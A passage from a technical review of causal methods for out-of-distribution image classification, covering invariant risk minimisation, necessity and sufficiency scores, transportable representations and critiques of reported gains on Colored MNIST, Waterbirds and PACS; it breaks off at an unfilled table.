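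Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret augmentation as an intervention on style that leaves the content unchanged, so content may influence style but not the reverse. This does not match Mao and colleagues' graph, which has an arrow from the spurious factors W to the causal factors Z, so an intervention on W could change Z.

A simulation with five content and five style variables confirmed the theorem. The representation explained at least 98% of the variance in content in every setting. It explained 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent and every style variable changed. When content influenced style, it explained 80%, presumably because content then predicts style. So an encoder may have separated the background from the content even if we can predict the background from its representation.

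Researchers are still looking for other conditions that would identify the two blocks; *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) is a recent example. It is less clear whether the existing theorems help outside simulations. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes an optical experiment in which researchers controlled the true factors and tested three methods, based on contrastive learning, multiple views and sequences of interventions. None recovered the factors, even up to the ambiguities that its own theory allows. The researchers used the methods off the shelf, so other architectures might do better, but recovering the factors behind a photograph of a bird in a marsh is much harder than in this experiment.

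### Separation with extra labels

The designer can also separate causal from spurious features if labels for the confounder are available. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the background. They compute a heatmap of the regions that influence each network's prediction and penalise overlap between the two heatmaps.

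On Waterbirds, the best version of the heatmap method reached 87.5% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 23.7% for ERM. GroupDRO, which uses the same labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, reached 86.0%, so most of the improvement over ERM was available without heatmaps. Heatmaps can also separate features only when they lie in different parts of the image. They help little when a bird's plumage is spurious and its shape is causal, because both occupy the same pixels.

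### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define spuriousness by how the label would change if someone changed the picture. They assume that annotators see only the image, so nothing confounds image and label. A hidden common cause C, such as the design of the scene, makes different parts of the picture occur together. Dogs often appear on grass, but adding grass to a picture of a cat would not make an annotator write "dog".

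Let F be a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), and write Y(F=1) for the label that the picture would get with the feature present. Wang and Jordan use three probabilities, which Pearl introduced:

- sufficiency: PS = P(Y(F=1) = 1 | F = 0, Y = 0)
- necessity: PN = P(Y(F=0) = 0 | F = 1, Y = 1)
- both together: PNS = P(Y(F=1) = 1 and Y(F=0) = 0)

They call a feature non-spurious if PS is high and efficient if PN is high. A dog's face is both. "A dog's face and four legs" is sufficient but not necessary, since a dog with one leg hidden is still a dog. PNS combines the two:

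PNS = P(F=1, Y=1) · PN + P(F=0, Y=0) · PS

Nobody can observe the label of the same picture both with and without the feature, so even a perfect experiment would not generally determine PNS. It does give a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y=1|do(F=1)) − P(Y=1|do(F=0))

The two sides are equal if adding the feature never removes the label. Wang and Jordan get the right-hand side from ordinary data by recovering C from the picture and using it for back-door adjustment. This requires three conditions. First, the picture must determine C, which they call pinpointability and check by fitting a model such as a VAE and seeing whether much uncertainty about C remains. Second, positivity must hold, meaning the feature can still take all its values once C is fixed. Third, the feature must depend on a set of pixels whose values can occur in every combination, which they call observability.

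These conditions tend to conflict. Many pixels make it easier to determine C, but a feature that depends on many pixels will probably be a function of C as well. Wang and Jordan suggest features based on a few pixels that are far apart. A bird's bill, by contrast, consists of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and its position varies between photographs.

### A simulation with two correlated features

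Wang and Jordan test the measure on two features and two labels. F₁ is present with probability 0.4. F₂ is a copy of F₁ that flips with probability p, so a small p means a strong association. The label Y₁ depends only on F₁, and Y₂ is 1 when both features are present. Each label then flips with probability 0.2.

F₂ has no influence on Y₁, but when p = 0.1, Y₁ = 1 in 71% of the cases with F₂ and only 24% of those without it. This 47-point difference makes F₂ look like a good feature. The difference disappears when we hold F₁ fixed, whereas F₁ still makes a 60-point difference when we hold F₂ fixed. Likewise, in Wang and Jordan's results, the score for F₂ alone rises as the association gets stronger, but the conditional score, which holds the other feature fixed, correctly marks F₂ as spurious for Y₁.

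The conditional score can show that F₂ is spurious only if F₁ is among the candidate features or C accounts for the association. When p = 0, the two features are identical, so nothing can separate them. Wang and Jordan's algorithm then excludes both, which is cautious but leaves no features to classify with.

Y₂ shows that the score of a causal feature can change between environments even when the labelling rule stays the same, because the score depends on what usually accompanies the feature. F₂ is computed from F₁, so setting F₁ to 1 usually turns on F₂ as well, and the lower bound on the PNS of F₁ is 0.6 × (1 − p). This bound is 0.54 for p = 0.1 but 0.30 for p = 0.5, where the features are independent.

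The algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, searches for features with high conditional scores. It penalises features that C predicts almost perfectly and features that depend on many pixels, then trains a classifier on the features it finds. On a version of Colored MNIST with only 3s and 8s, its accuracy stayed close to the theoretical maximum however strongly colour and digit were associated in training, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell quickly as the association grew stronger.

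The results on CelebA's photographs of faces were weaker. For five pairs of attributes whose association reversed between training and testing, CAUSAL-REP was right 52% to 59% of the time and an ordinary network 50% to 57%. When sex was the shortcut, CAUSAL-REP recognised goatees with 73% accuracy and moustaches with 79%, against 57% and 56% for the ordinary network. A plain VAE representation had higher averages, 87% and 86%, but its results varied widely between runs. Wang and Jordan point out that positivity fails here, since only men in these data have goatees or moustaches.

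Wang and Jordan also propose a way around the impossibility of disentanglement, requiring every combination of the factors' values to be possible rather than requiring the factors to be independent. If a and b each range from 0 to 1, the pairs (a, b) fill a square, but the pairs (a + b, a − b) do not fill a rectangle, because a − b must be 0 when a + b is 2. This requirement rules out many representations that mix the factors, but not all. Locatello and colleagues' theorem also covers uniform distributions on a square, so some mixed representations fill the same square. Wang and Jordan's identifiability theorem therefore needs further conditions on how two representations may be related, and they credit colleagues with finding a counterexample to an earlier version.

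### Choosing segments by their scores

In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Chen Cheng and Ang Li apply necessity and sufficiency to segments of a representation. They train a classifier on all the segments, then test each segment in two ways:

1. They overwrite it with the same segment from other training pictures. If a correct prediction becomes wrong, the segment was necessary.
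2. They keep it and overwrite all the others. If the prediction is still correct, the segment was sufficient.

The PNS score is the share of pictures that the classifier originally got right and for which the segment was both necessary and sufficient. Cheng and Li rank the segments by combining each segment's worst necessity and sufficiency results across the training environments. They then train a new classifier on the few highest-ranked segments.

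Cheng and Li prove that the causal segments of a representation get higher scores on average than the spurious ones, given three assumptions. The causal factors must predict the label in the same way everywhere, the association between spurious factors and the label must vary, and each segment must already contain mainly causal or mainly spurious information. The last assumption amounts to the separation we were looking for. They explain that they need it because mixing the coordinates of a representation and adjusting the classifier to compensate changes what the segments mean but leaves every prediction the same.

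The scores also describe the classifier's predictions, not the annotators' labels. Suppose that in the Waterbirds training set, one segment holds the bird and another the background. If the classifier uses only the background, the background segment gets a PNS of about 0.35 and the bird segment gets 0. If it uses only the bird, the bird segment gets about 0.36. Within one environment, the score mostly reflects what the classifier has learned to use. Finding the causal segment requires training environments in which the shortcut varies.

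The ranking formula also has an optional stability term, with weight λ, that works against the necessity term by raising a segment's score if overwriting the segment leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose there is one training environment and the classifier gets every picture right. Let q be the share of predictions that remain right after the overwriting. Necessity then contributes −q to the ranking and stability contributes −λ(1 − q). With λ = 1 the two add up to −1 for every segment, so necessity has no influence, and with a larger λ the sum is higher for less necessary segments.

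The reported results are nevertheless strong. Cheng and Li made eight versions of MNIST, trained on four (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested on the others (rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned). With the best three segments, average accuracy on the test versions was 87.4%, compared with 57.9% for ERM and 73.0% for the next-best method. Most of the advantage came from inverted and thinned digits. On PACS, with two environments for training and two for testing, the method averaged 91.4% against 83.5% for ERM and was the best of eight methods on five of the six splits. Cheng and Li report no comparison with randomly chosen segments, so some of the gain may come from the encoder or from using a smaller representation.

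## Using several training environments or a known causal diagram

Cheng and Li's ranking of segments relies on shortcuts that vary between training environments. A record of which environment each picture came from reveals this variation. If a designer pools equal numbers of pictures from the two training environments of the two-class Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 85% of the time and looks like a better clue than shape, which matches it 75% of the time. Only the record shows that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

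### Features that predict the label equally well everywhere

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016. It assumes that environments may differ in any mechanism except the one that produces the label from its direct causes. The label's distribution given those causes is then the same in every environment, so ICP tests subsets of the recorded variables for this property. Testing subsets is impractical for images, because even 20 variables have about a million subsets and a single pixel is rarely a meaningful cause.

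Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features instead. It looks for a function Φ of the image such that E[Y|Φ(X)], the average label given the features, is the same in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the objective for K environments as

minimise (1/K) Σ_e R_e(Φ, w) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(Φ, ·) in every environment e

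Here R_e is the average loss in environment e and w is a classifier that takes the features as input. Since this condition is hard to impose exactly, IRM in practice adds a penalty with weight λ:

(1/K) Σ_e [R_e(Φ, w) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(Φ, w)‖²]

The gradient ∇_w R_e is zero when no small change to w would lower the loss in that environment. With log-loss, a classifier that uses only colour cannot have a zero gradient in both environments, because the best such classifier would give the matching label a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, and no single w can do both.

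The choice of loss affects whether IRM removes a shortcut. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) points out that if the loss is the error rate, IRM's condition only requires the environments to agree on which label is more probable. In Colored MNIST, following the colour is then the best way to use colour in both environments. Its average error is 15%, compared with 25% for shape, so IRM would keep the shortcut. The paper proposes requiring agreement at every probability threshold, but leaves open whether this works with limited data.

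IRM also does not aim to estimate P(Y|do(X)). In the worked adjustment, the share of waterbird shapes labeled "waterbird" fell from 96% in the source to 82% in the target. Shape alone therefore fails the invariance condition, even though its causal effect stays at 0.89. If a hidden cause affects both the background and the label, there may be no informative feature that satisfies it.

### Too few environments

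Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and all features are normally distributed. The average of each causal feature is a fixed multiple of y, while for spurious features the multiple depends on the environment.

Suppose two spurious features, colour and brightness, each have variance 1. In one training environment, colour has mean 2y and brightness has mean 0. In the other, the means are swapped. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so it predicts the label correctly 92% of the time in each. The sum meets IRM's invariance requirement and lowers the loss, so IRM uses it. In a new environment where both features have mean −y, the sum is right only 8% of the time. Adding that environment to the training data would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

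Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when Φ and the image's dependence on its features are linear, and under mild conditions, any informative IRM solution uses only causal features if there are more environments than spurious features. Without that many environments, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the best purely causal predictor. There can also be a solution that uses only spurious features and makes fewer errors than the causal predictor in the training environments.

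Colored MNIST is unusually favourable to IRM because it has two training environments and one obvious spurious feature. Training on PACS normally involves three environments, but drawings and photographs surely differ in more than two respects.

IRM can also fail when the model is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a Φ that outputs only the causal features for pictures close to the training data and all the features for everything else. Its IRM penalty is almost the same as if it always output only the causal features, because the share of training pictures for which it outputs all the features shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. But in an environment far enough from the training data, the predictor behaves almost exactly like one trained with ERM. If the spurious associations are reversed strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the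 time.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Still, it means that a small penalty is no evidence of invariance outside the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also say that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible target environments, ERM could be expected to do just as well.

### Does the invariant part contain everything about the label?

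In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) divide tasks according to how much the invariant features reveal. The features are fully informative if, in every environment, the rest of the image adds nothing about the label once we know them:

Y independent of X given Φ(X)

They are partially informative if the rest of the image does add something in at least one environment.

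In the usual two-class Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is only partially informative about the label because some labels are wrong. The colours follow the final label even when it is wrong, so colour carries information about the label that shape lacks. In another version, the labels have no errors, so shape is fully informative. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) improved on empirical risk minimization (ERM) by 50% in the first version and did no better than ERM in the second.

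Ahuja and colleagues think that most image datasets with human labels are fully informative, with rare exceptions such as blurred objects that annotators recognise by the background. Waterbirds is fully informative because the bird determines the label. Mao and colleagues' graph describes the partially informative case, since the background carries information about the hidden cause. The conditions that favour IRM are therefore also those with some confounding to remove.

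To see why IRM fails in the fully informative case, take a causal feature x₁ that equals the label, 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x₂ that usually equals x₁. Consider a classifier that answers 1 when

x₁ + 0.9·x₂ − 0.95 ≥ 0

Suppose the label equals x₁, and a classifier predicts 1 when x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.95 is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. Its error is therefore zero in every training environment where x₁ and x₂ take only those values, so errors in these environments can't show that it uses x₂. If x₂ can be −1 in the target environment, the classifier is wrong when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, since 1 − 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.85.

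The failure depends on support, the set of values that occur with non-zero probability. Ahuja and colleagues prove the following for linear classification with fully informative features, assuming bounded features and a gap between the two classes in the training data:

| What the training data cover | ERM and IRM | With an information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Not all causal feature values in the target | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |
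| All causal values, but not all spurious values | Fail | Succeed |
| All combinations of causal and spurious values | Succeed | Succeed |

The first row holds for any deterministic method. If there is a gap between the classes, several boundaries fit the training data, and whichever one the method picks can be wrong for a target with pictures inside the gap. The last row resembles the positivity condition. A classifier that makes no avoidable errors on any combination can use the background without harm, as long as the target contains no new combinations. This assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation, so it doesn't conflict with the failures of ordinary networks on Waterbirds.

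An information bottleneck discards information the classifier does not need by favouring, among predictors with equally low error, the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In the example above, x₁ alone has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If x₂ agrees with x₁ 90% of the time, keeping both raises the entropy to about 1.02. The guarantee in the middle row also requires the spurious features to contain some noise of their own. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the output's variance instead of its entropy because variance is easier to compute.

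The theorem for partially informative features covers linear regression. With more than 2d suitably varied training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions, IRM succeeds and ERM fails, even if the target environment has feature values that never occur in training. A bottleneck without the IRM penalty also fails, because a single spurious feature can be simpler than several causal ones.

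Since a designer may not know which case applies, Ahuja and colleagues suggest using both penalties, but their own tests indicate this is not always safe. On one fully informative task with three environments, ERM was wrong 42% of the time and IRM 45%, while the bottleneck made no errors with or without the IRM penalty. With six environments, the bottleneck alone was wrong 2% of the time, but adding the IRM penalty raised the error rate to 43%.

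### Sensitivity ratios and the conditions they need

IRM changes how a model learns. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for models that someone has already trained. It works as follows:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each other environment, replace feature j with random values of that feature from the reference, and measure the average absolute change in the model's output.
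3. Divide the variance of these changes across environments by the square of their mean. This is the normalised sensitivity ratio.

The ratio is meant to be zero for a causal feature and positive for a spurious one. Suppose three cameras took the photographs. Brightness is spurious and has a standard deviation of 1 for each camera, but its average is 1 unit higher for the second camera and 2 units higher for the third than for the reference camera. For a linear model that gives brightness a weight of 1, the changes are 1.40 and 2.10, so the ratio is 0.04. For a causal feature that also has a standard deviation of 1 but has the same distribution for every camera, both changes are 1.13, so the ratio is 0.

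Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio separates the two kinds of feature in a linear model if there are at least three environments, the model uses every feature, and the spurious features shift by unequal distances from the reference. They also describe where it fails:

- If the third camera is 1 unit darker instead of 2 units brighter, both changes are 1.40 and the ratio is 0.
- When shifts are small, halving them makes the ratio about 16 times smaller.
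- A feature that mixes causal and spurious information gets a low ratio if it is mostly causal.
- If the distribution of a causal feature changes between environments, the test can mistake it for a spurious one.

IRM and the ratio have different weaknesses. In simulations with spurious shifts of 1, −1 and 0, and the last environment as the reference, IRM ranked the features perfectly, while the ratio did no better than chance. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the ratio ranked them perfectly and IRM was less reliable.

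The last condition in the list is a serious restriction, because the frequency of a species is likely to differ between sites. For a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends only on the feature's distributions and not on the model. The test then finds features whose distributions shift, and these are the spurious ones only if the condition holds.

The main test on real data seems to violate this assumption. Vlontzos and colleagues divided two years of bicycle rentals into five groups by month and counted temperature as a causal feature, although its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between groups. The best versions reached a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked as most causal. A random ranking would have averaged 0.67, since 8 of the 12 features were causal. The test also treats each input as a separate feature, so for photographs it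 would need a representation that already separates causal from spurious information.

### Transportable representations

Records from the training environments show what has varied so far. A selection diagram also marks what could vary in the target, which sometimes makes it possible to choose better features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call a representation R = φ(X) transportable if the diagram and the source distributions determine E*[Y|φ(X) = r], the average label in the target for each value r of the representation.

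Keeping less information can make a representation worse in this respect, even if P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. In a simplified version of their example, a picture may show webbed feet, long legs or both. Suppose the label is "waterbird" for 90% of pictures with only webbed feet and 20% of those with only long legs. A representation that just counts these features gives both kinds of picture the value 1. In the target, the share of waterbirds among pictures with that value could be anything between 20% and 90%, depending on the proportions of the two kinds.

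They also show that causal features are not always the best to use. In one of their models, X₁ is the only causal feature, and two of the others have mechanisms that may change in the target. The first source shares one of these mechanisms with the target, and the second source shares the other. A designer can compute the target's label probabilities from a representation that includes X₁ and information about the other features, taking each part of the formula from the source where it is valid. In simulations, ERM on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing. A classifier that used X₁ alone did better, and the one based on the diagram did best once there was enough data.

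### Three rules for the same task

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which an effect of the label is the best feature. All variables are 0 or 1. The label Y is normally 1 when an odd number of its ten causes are 1, but a hidden variable U reverses it in 20% of records. W copies U, with errors in 1% of records in the first source environment, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. Z, the effect of the label, copies Y in 90% of records and W in the rest, in every environment.

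The table shows the error rates they report for three rules:

| Rule | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The equations give target errors of 50% for the rule that uses W, 20% for the ten causes and 5% for Z. The rule that uses W fails exactly when W is a wrong copy of U, so it is nearly perfect in the first source and useless in the target. The error from the ten causes is stable because they carry no information about U. Z is wrong only if it copied W and W differs from Y, which can happen in at most 10% of records, however W changes.

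This is compatible with the results showing that the causal predictor is the safest choice, because those results assume that the mechanisms of the label's effects can change in the target environment. Here the designer knows that the mechanism of Z will stay the same. Skin photographs with biopsy labels are a similar case. The lesion is an effect of the disease, so a classifier that could use only causes would have to ignore it.

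### Bounding the error when the diagram leaves it open

The diagram and the source data often do not determine a classifier's error in the target, but one can still look for the largest error compatible with both. With one input and one label, each 0 or 1, every record has one of four response types: the label is always 0, always 1, equal to the input or the opposite of the input. Each environment has eight unknown probabilities, one for every combination of input and response type. These must reproduce the source data, and if two environments share a labelling mechanism, their response types must have the same frequencies. Finding the largest possible error is then a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

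For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network, give environments the same network wherever the diagram says they share a mechanism, and adjust the rest by gradient steps to make the classifier's error as large as possible. A second procedure uses this search to train a classifier. It generates data from the worst target found so far, adds them to a collection, retrains the classifier to minimise its largest error over the collection, and repeats. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the resulting classifier has the smallest possible worst-case error. In the three-rule example, the procedure found the rule that uses only Z.

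In practice, the search can stop too early. In their example with two sources, Jalaldoust and colleagues report an error of at most 18% for the rule that predicts the opposite of the input, but the constraints they print allow an error of 91%. In the source that shares the target's labelling, 77% of labels are 0, so 77% of records could have the type "always 0" and 23% the type "always 1". In the target, 14% of inputs are 1. If all of these fall on "always 1" records, the label equals the input in 77% + 14% = 91% of records, and the rule is wrong in all of them.

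Similarly, the search found a worst-case error of 90% for the rule that uses W, but that rule is wrong nearly every time on a target where W is nearly always the opposite of U. The search's figures are therefore better read as errors that could occur than as guaranteed upper limits.

### The worst case for Colored MNIST

In their diagram for two-class Colored MNIST, the annotators label a grey digit, the label influences the colour, and the digit and colour together make the image. Only the mechanism of the colour may change. The distribution of images z and labels y in the target is then

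P*(z, y) = P(y) Σ_c P*(c|y) P(z|c, y)

where c is the colour. The source data supply everything except P*(c|y), which amounts to two unknown numbers, the share of red digits for each label. The worst target gives each label whichever colour causes more errors, so a designer with colour records could also work out the worst case from four ordinary error rates.

| Training method | Worst-case error |
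|---|---|
| ERM | about 0.95 |
| Group robust training | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Training against the worst-case search | about 0.25 |

The first three methods can all do worse than random guessing, which has an error of 0.50. Group robust training minimised the larger of the errors in the two source environments. Colour is right more often than shape in both, so this objective also favours colour. These worst-case errors are higher than the usual benchmark results because they come from a search for the least favourable target, whereas a benchmark uses one fixed target.

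The lowest possible worst-case error is 0.25, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their method receives the diagram. A classifier trained on grey images has the same worst-case error. Anyone who knows that only colour is unreliable could remove it by hand, so the experiment confirms that the procedure can find a known answer. The procedure would be more useful where a designer can record an unstable feature but can't delete it from the picture.

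### Drawing the diagram for photographs

The one-arrow diagram of Mao and colleagues is too coarse for a useful bound, because it lets the image's mechanism change in any way. To do better, a designer has to know several things about what lies behind the pixels:

1. The variables that shape the picture, such as species, site, season, lighting and camera, and the arrows between them.
2. Whether the label comes before or after the picture, and which hidden causes it shares with these variables.
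3. For each source, which mechanisms may differ from those in the target.
4. The values of the unstable variables for enough training pictures. In the Colored MNIST formula, estimating P(z|c, y) requires a record of each picture's colour.

The third item is the hardest because it concerns an environment from which there may be no data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose two assumptions that designers can use if they cannot draw the diagram. The first is that any mechanism that is the same in all the sources is also the same in the target, and the second is that no invariance in the source data is a coincidence. Under these assumptions, a representation φ is transportable exactly when E[Y|φ(X)] is the same in every source.

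Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer, then used in autumn. If the rule for switching on the lamp was the same in both seasons, the designer assumes that it will be the same in autumn, although the amount of light may change. This seems reasonable for one room but less convincing when the environments are countries. A causal diagram can also represent knowledge that the target differs from every source, which the invariance assumption cannot, so a diagram sometimes permits features that the invariance test would reject.

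A small amount of labelled data from the target can replace part of this work. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) studies predictors that combine several mechanisms, each learned from source data. The method in an earlier version of the paper uses limited target data but still takes the causal graphs and the list of possible differences as input. Its variables are discrete, so a designer would first have to turn each photograph into categories such as species, scene and lighting.

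## Testing whether an accuracy gain comes from the causal effect

The two estimation methods are Mao and colleagues' averaging over second images and Nguyen and colleagues' style transfer. The main evidence for both is their accuracy in new environments. But a method can gain accuracy there without estimating P(Y|do(X)), for instance because it uses a better network, trains on more varied images or averages more predictions. Both groups also tested partial versions of their methods, so we can work out roughly how much each step adds to accuracy.

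### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Mao and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM), their own network with a single forward pass, and their full method, which averages over 10 representations and 256 second images. The last two columns show the difference, in percentage points, between ERM and the single pass, and between the single pass and the full method.

| Test | ERM | One pass | Full method | Change from network | Change from averaging |
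|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class Colored MNIST, test colours | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% | +30.5 | +12.6 |
| Ten-class Colored MNIST, training colours | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% | −2.1 | −14.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% | +19.6 | +6.3 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary test pictures | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% | −0.5 | 0 |

These were strong results for 2022. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached only 18.5%, even though it used a record of the environments. On Waterbirds, the full method scored one point higher than group robust training, which requires background labels. But averaging, the step that corresponds to the causal formula, accounts for only 29% of the gain on Colored MNIST and 24% on Waterbirds.

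The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Published ERM accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group ranges from 23.7% (Medina and colleagues) to 70.8% (Puli and colleagues), with different pretraining and tuning. Against the higher figure, the full method's gain would be 7 points instead of 26.

It is also unclear which second image the single pass used. Mao and colleagues set the number of second images to one, but they call this version "a traditional single forward pass", which could mean that the network received patches of the picture it was classifying. If it received a random training picture instead, its expected output was the same as the full method's, and averaging only removed noise from the random choice.

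The drop on the training colours suggests that the network received the picture's own patches in the single passes. The full method got 17.1% of those pictures wrong, while single passes were wrong only 2.6% of the time. Even if all the single-pass errors fell on those 17.1%, single passes would get them right about 85% of the time. If the single passes had used random second images, averaging would have had to turn these mostly correct predictions into wrong ones, which could happen only if the rare errors were much more confident than the correct predictions. If they used the picture's own patches, the drop would be easy to explain, because averaging would have removed information about the colour.

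Mao and colleagues do not report results for the same readout trained on the representation alone, without a second image. This control would show how much of the "network" step comes from the encoder and how much from the second image.

### Small gains on ImageNet tests

The remaining results depend heavily on the encoder, so the table gives ranges across three contrastive encoders and, where Mao and colleagues tested them, three supervised ones.

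| Test and encoders | Change from network | Change from averaging | Total gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 adversarial backgrounds, contrastive | +0.3 to +2.5 | +0.2 to +1.0 | +0.4 to +3.4 |
| ImageNet-Rendition, contrastive | −2.1 to −1.0 | +2.5 to +3.0 | +0.4 to +1.8 |
| ImageNet-Rendition, supervised | +4.4 to +5.9 | +0.9 to +1.3 | +5.3 to +7.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, contrastive | −4.3 to −2.5 | +4.6 to +5.2 | +1.0 to +2.1 |
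| ImageNet-Sketch, supervised | +4.7 to +6.1 | +2.3 to +3.4 | +7.5 to +8.5 |

With contrastive encoders on Rendition and Sketch, the network does worse than ERM before the averaging step and better after it. This doesn't show that averaging removed any confounding. A random second picture would add noise, and patches of a black-and-white sketch would look unlike anything in the training set. Averaging over many training pictures could help with both problems.

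The rival method RSC beat the full method on Rendition with two of the supervised encoders. On Sketch, it trailed the full method by only 0.03 to 1.0 points with supervised encoders.

Another problem is that Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy on the same pictures they used to choose the model, because neither dataset in these two tests has separate validation and test parts. If ten versions of a network are equally good on average, but their accuracy on a given test set varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the average.

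This bias largely cancels if every method has the same number of versions to choose from and accuracy varies equally between them. If a method has more settings to choose from, its accuracy is inflated more. The gains of one or two points with contrastive encoders are small enough for this difference to matter, but the larger gains with supervised encoders are harder to explain this way.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) call choosing a model by its accuracy in the test environment "oracle" selection, and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. When they report oracle results, they label them, limit each algorithm to 20 candidate models and do not allow early stopping. Selecting on data from the training environments instead can pick a poor model. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) shows that networks with high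 accuracy on such data can do badly in the test environment, probably because the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

### What each step of style transfer adds

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on PACS, using a ResNet-18 and the version that combines both kinds of style transfer. Each column gives accuracy on one environment when that environment was left out of training.

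| Version | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| Restyled pictures as ordinary augmentation | 84.8% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 79.1% | 84.8% |
| Front-door loss in training only | 85.1% | 79.1% | 96.4% | 79.0% | 84.9% |
| Front-door loss, and averaging at test time | 87.5% | 80.9% | 96.9% | 81.9% | 86.8% |

Of the total gain of 7.3 points, augmentation supplies 5.3, the front-door loss 0.1 and averaging at test time 1.9. So the front-door loss, which brings the causal derivation into the training objective, makes almost no difference by itself. The experiment also doesn't test ordinary augmentation in training combined with averaging at test time. If that combination also reached 86.8%, the front-door loss would be unnecessary.

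Nguyen and colleagues suggest that averaging could also improve accuracy because restyling maps a picture from a new environment back to the styles the classifier knows. The results fit this explanation well. Averaging helped most on sketches (2.9 points), which look least like the other environments, and least on photographs (0.5 points). Giving a sketch the colours and textures of familiar pictures could help a classifier even if nothing confounds image and label.

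A larger network improved accuracy about as much as the augmentation did. In Nguyen and colleagues' results on PACS, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Their full method reached 88.8% with ResNet-50, so its advantage over ERM shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, the advantage grew slightly with the larger network.

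CIRL, another causal method, assumes a graph without hidden confounders. Its published accuracy on PACS is 86.3% with ResNet-18, just below Nguyen and colleagues' result, and 90.1% with ResNet-50, above theirs. (Nguyen and colleagues could not reproduce the ResNet-18 figure and got 85.7% at best.) CIRL also uses an extra component that hides some features during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph. Even so, CIRL's results make high accuracy on PACS weak evidence for a graph with a hidden confounder.

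### Averaging as an ensemble

Averaging several noisy predictions usually improves accuracy, whatever the reason for the noise. Suppose the right label's score exceeds the best wrong label's by 0.5 on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single prediction is right 69% of the time, and the average of ten independent predictions is right 94% of the time. Real predictions for the same picture are correlated, so averaging them helps less.

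Ensembling could explain much of the gain from test-time averaging on PACS, where accuracy tended to rise as Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of style images from one to four. It does not explain Mao and colleagues' results on Colored MNIST, because an ensemble should not lose 14.5 points on the training colours. There, averaging seems to have removed something that helped in training and hurt in testing, as a causal adjustment would be expected to do, although a simpler mechanism has the same effect.

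### A branch that absorbs the background

Consider a readout that adds up the evidence from its two inputs. With two labels, its logit (the logarithm of the odds of "waterbird") is

logit = f(r) + g(x′)

In a new invented dataset, a coin toss chooses the label before the picture exists. The bird's shape matches the label 80% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time, independently of each other once we know the label. Write s for the shape and b for the background, each +1 if it points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird". The correct logit in the source is

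ln(0.8/0.2)·s + ln(0.9/0.1)·b = 1.39·s + 2.20·b

If the representation and the patches come from the same picture, the network can divide the background's contribution between the branches in any proportion:

f(r) = 1.39·s + 2.20·a·b

g(x′) = 2.20·(1 − a)·b′

Here b′ is the background of the second picture and a is the share of the background evidence that stays in f. During training b′ = b, so the loss is the same for every a from 0 to 1. At test time the program averages over second pictures, half with water and half with land, so the sign of f(r) decides the label. The shape outweighs the background if a is below 1.39/2.20, or about 0.63, so the second branch has to absorb only about 37% of the background evidence.

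| Readout | Background matches label 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
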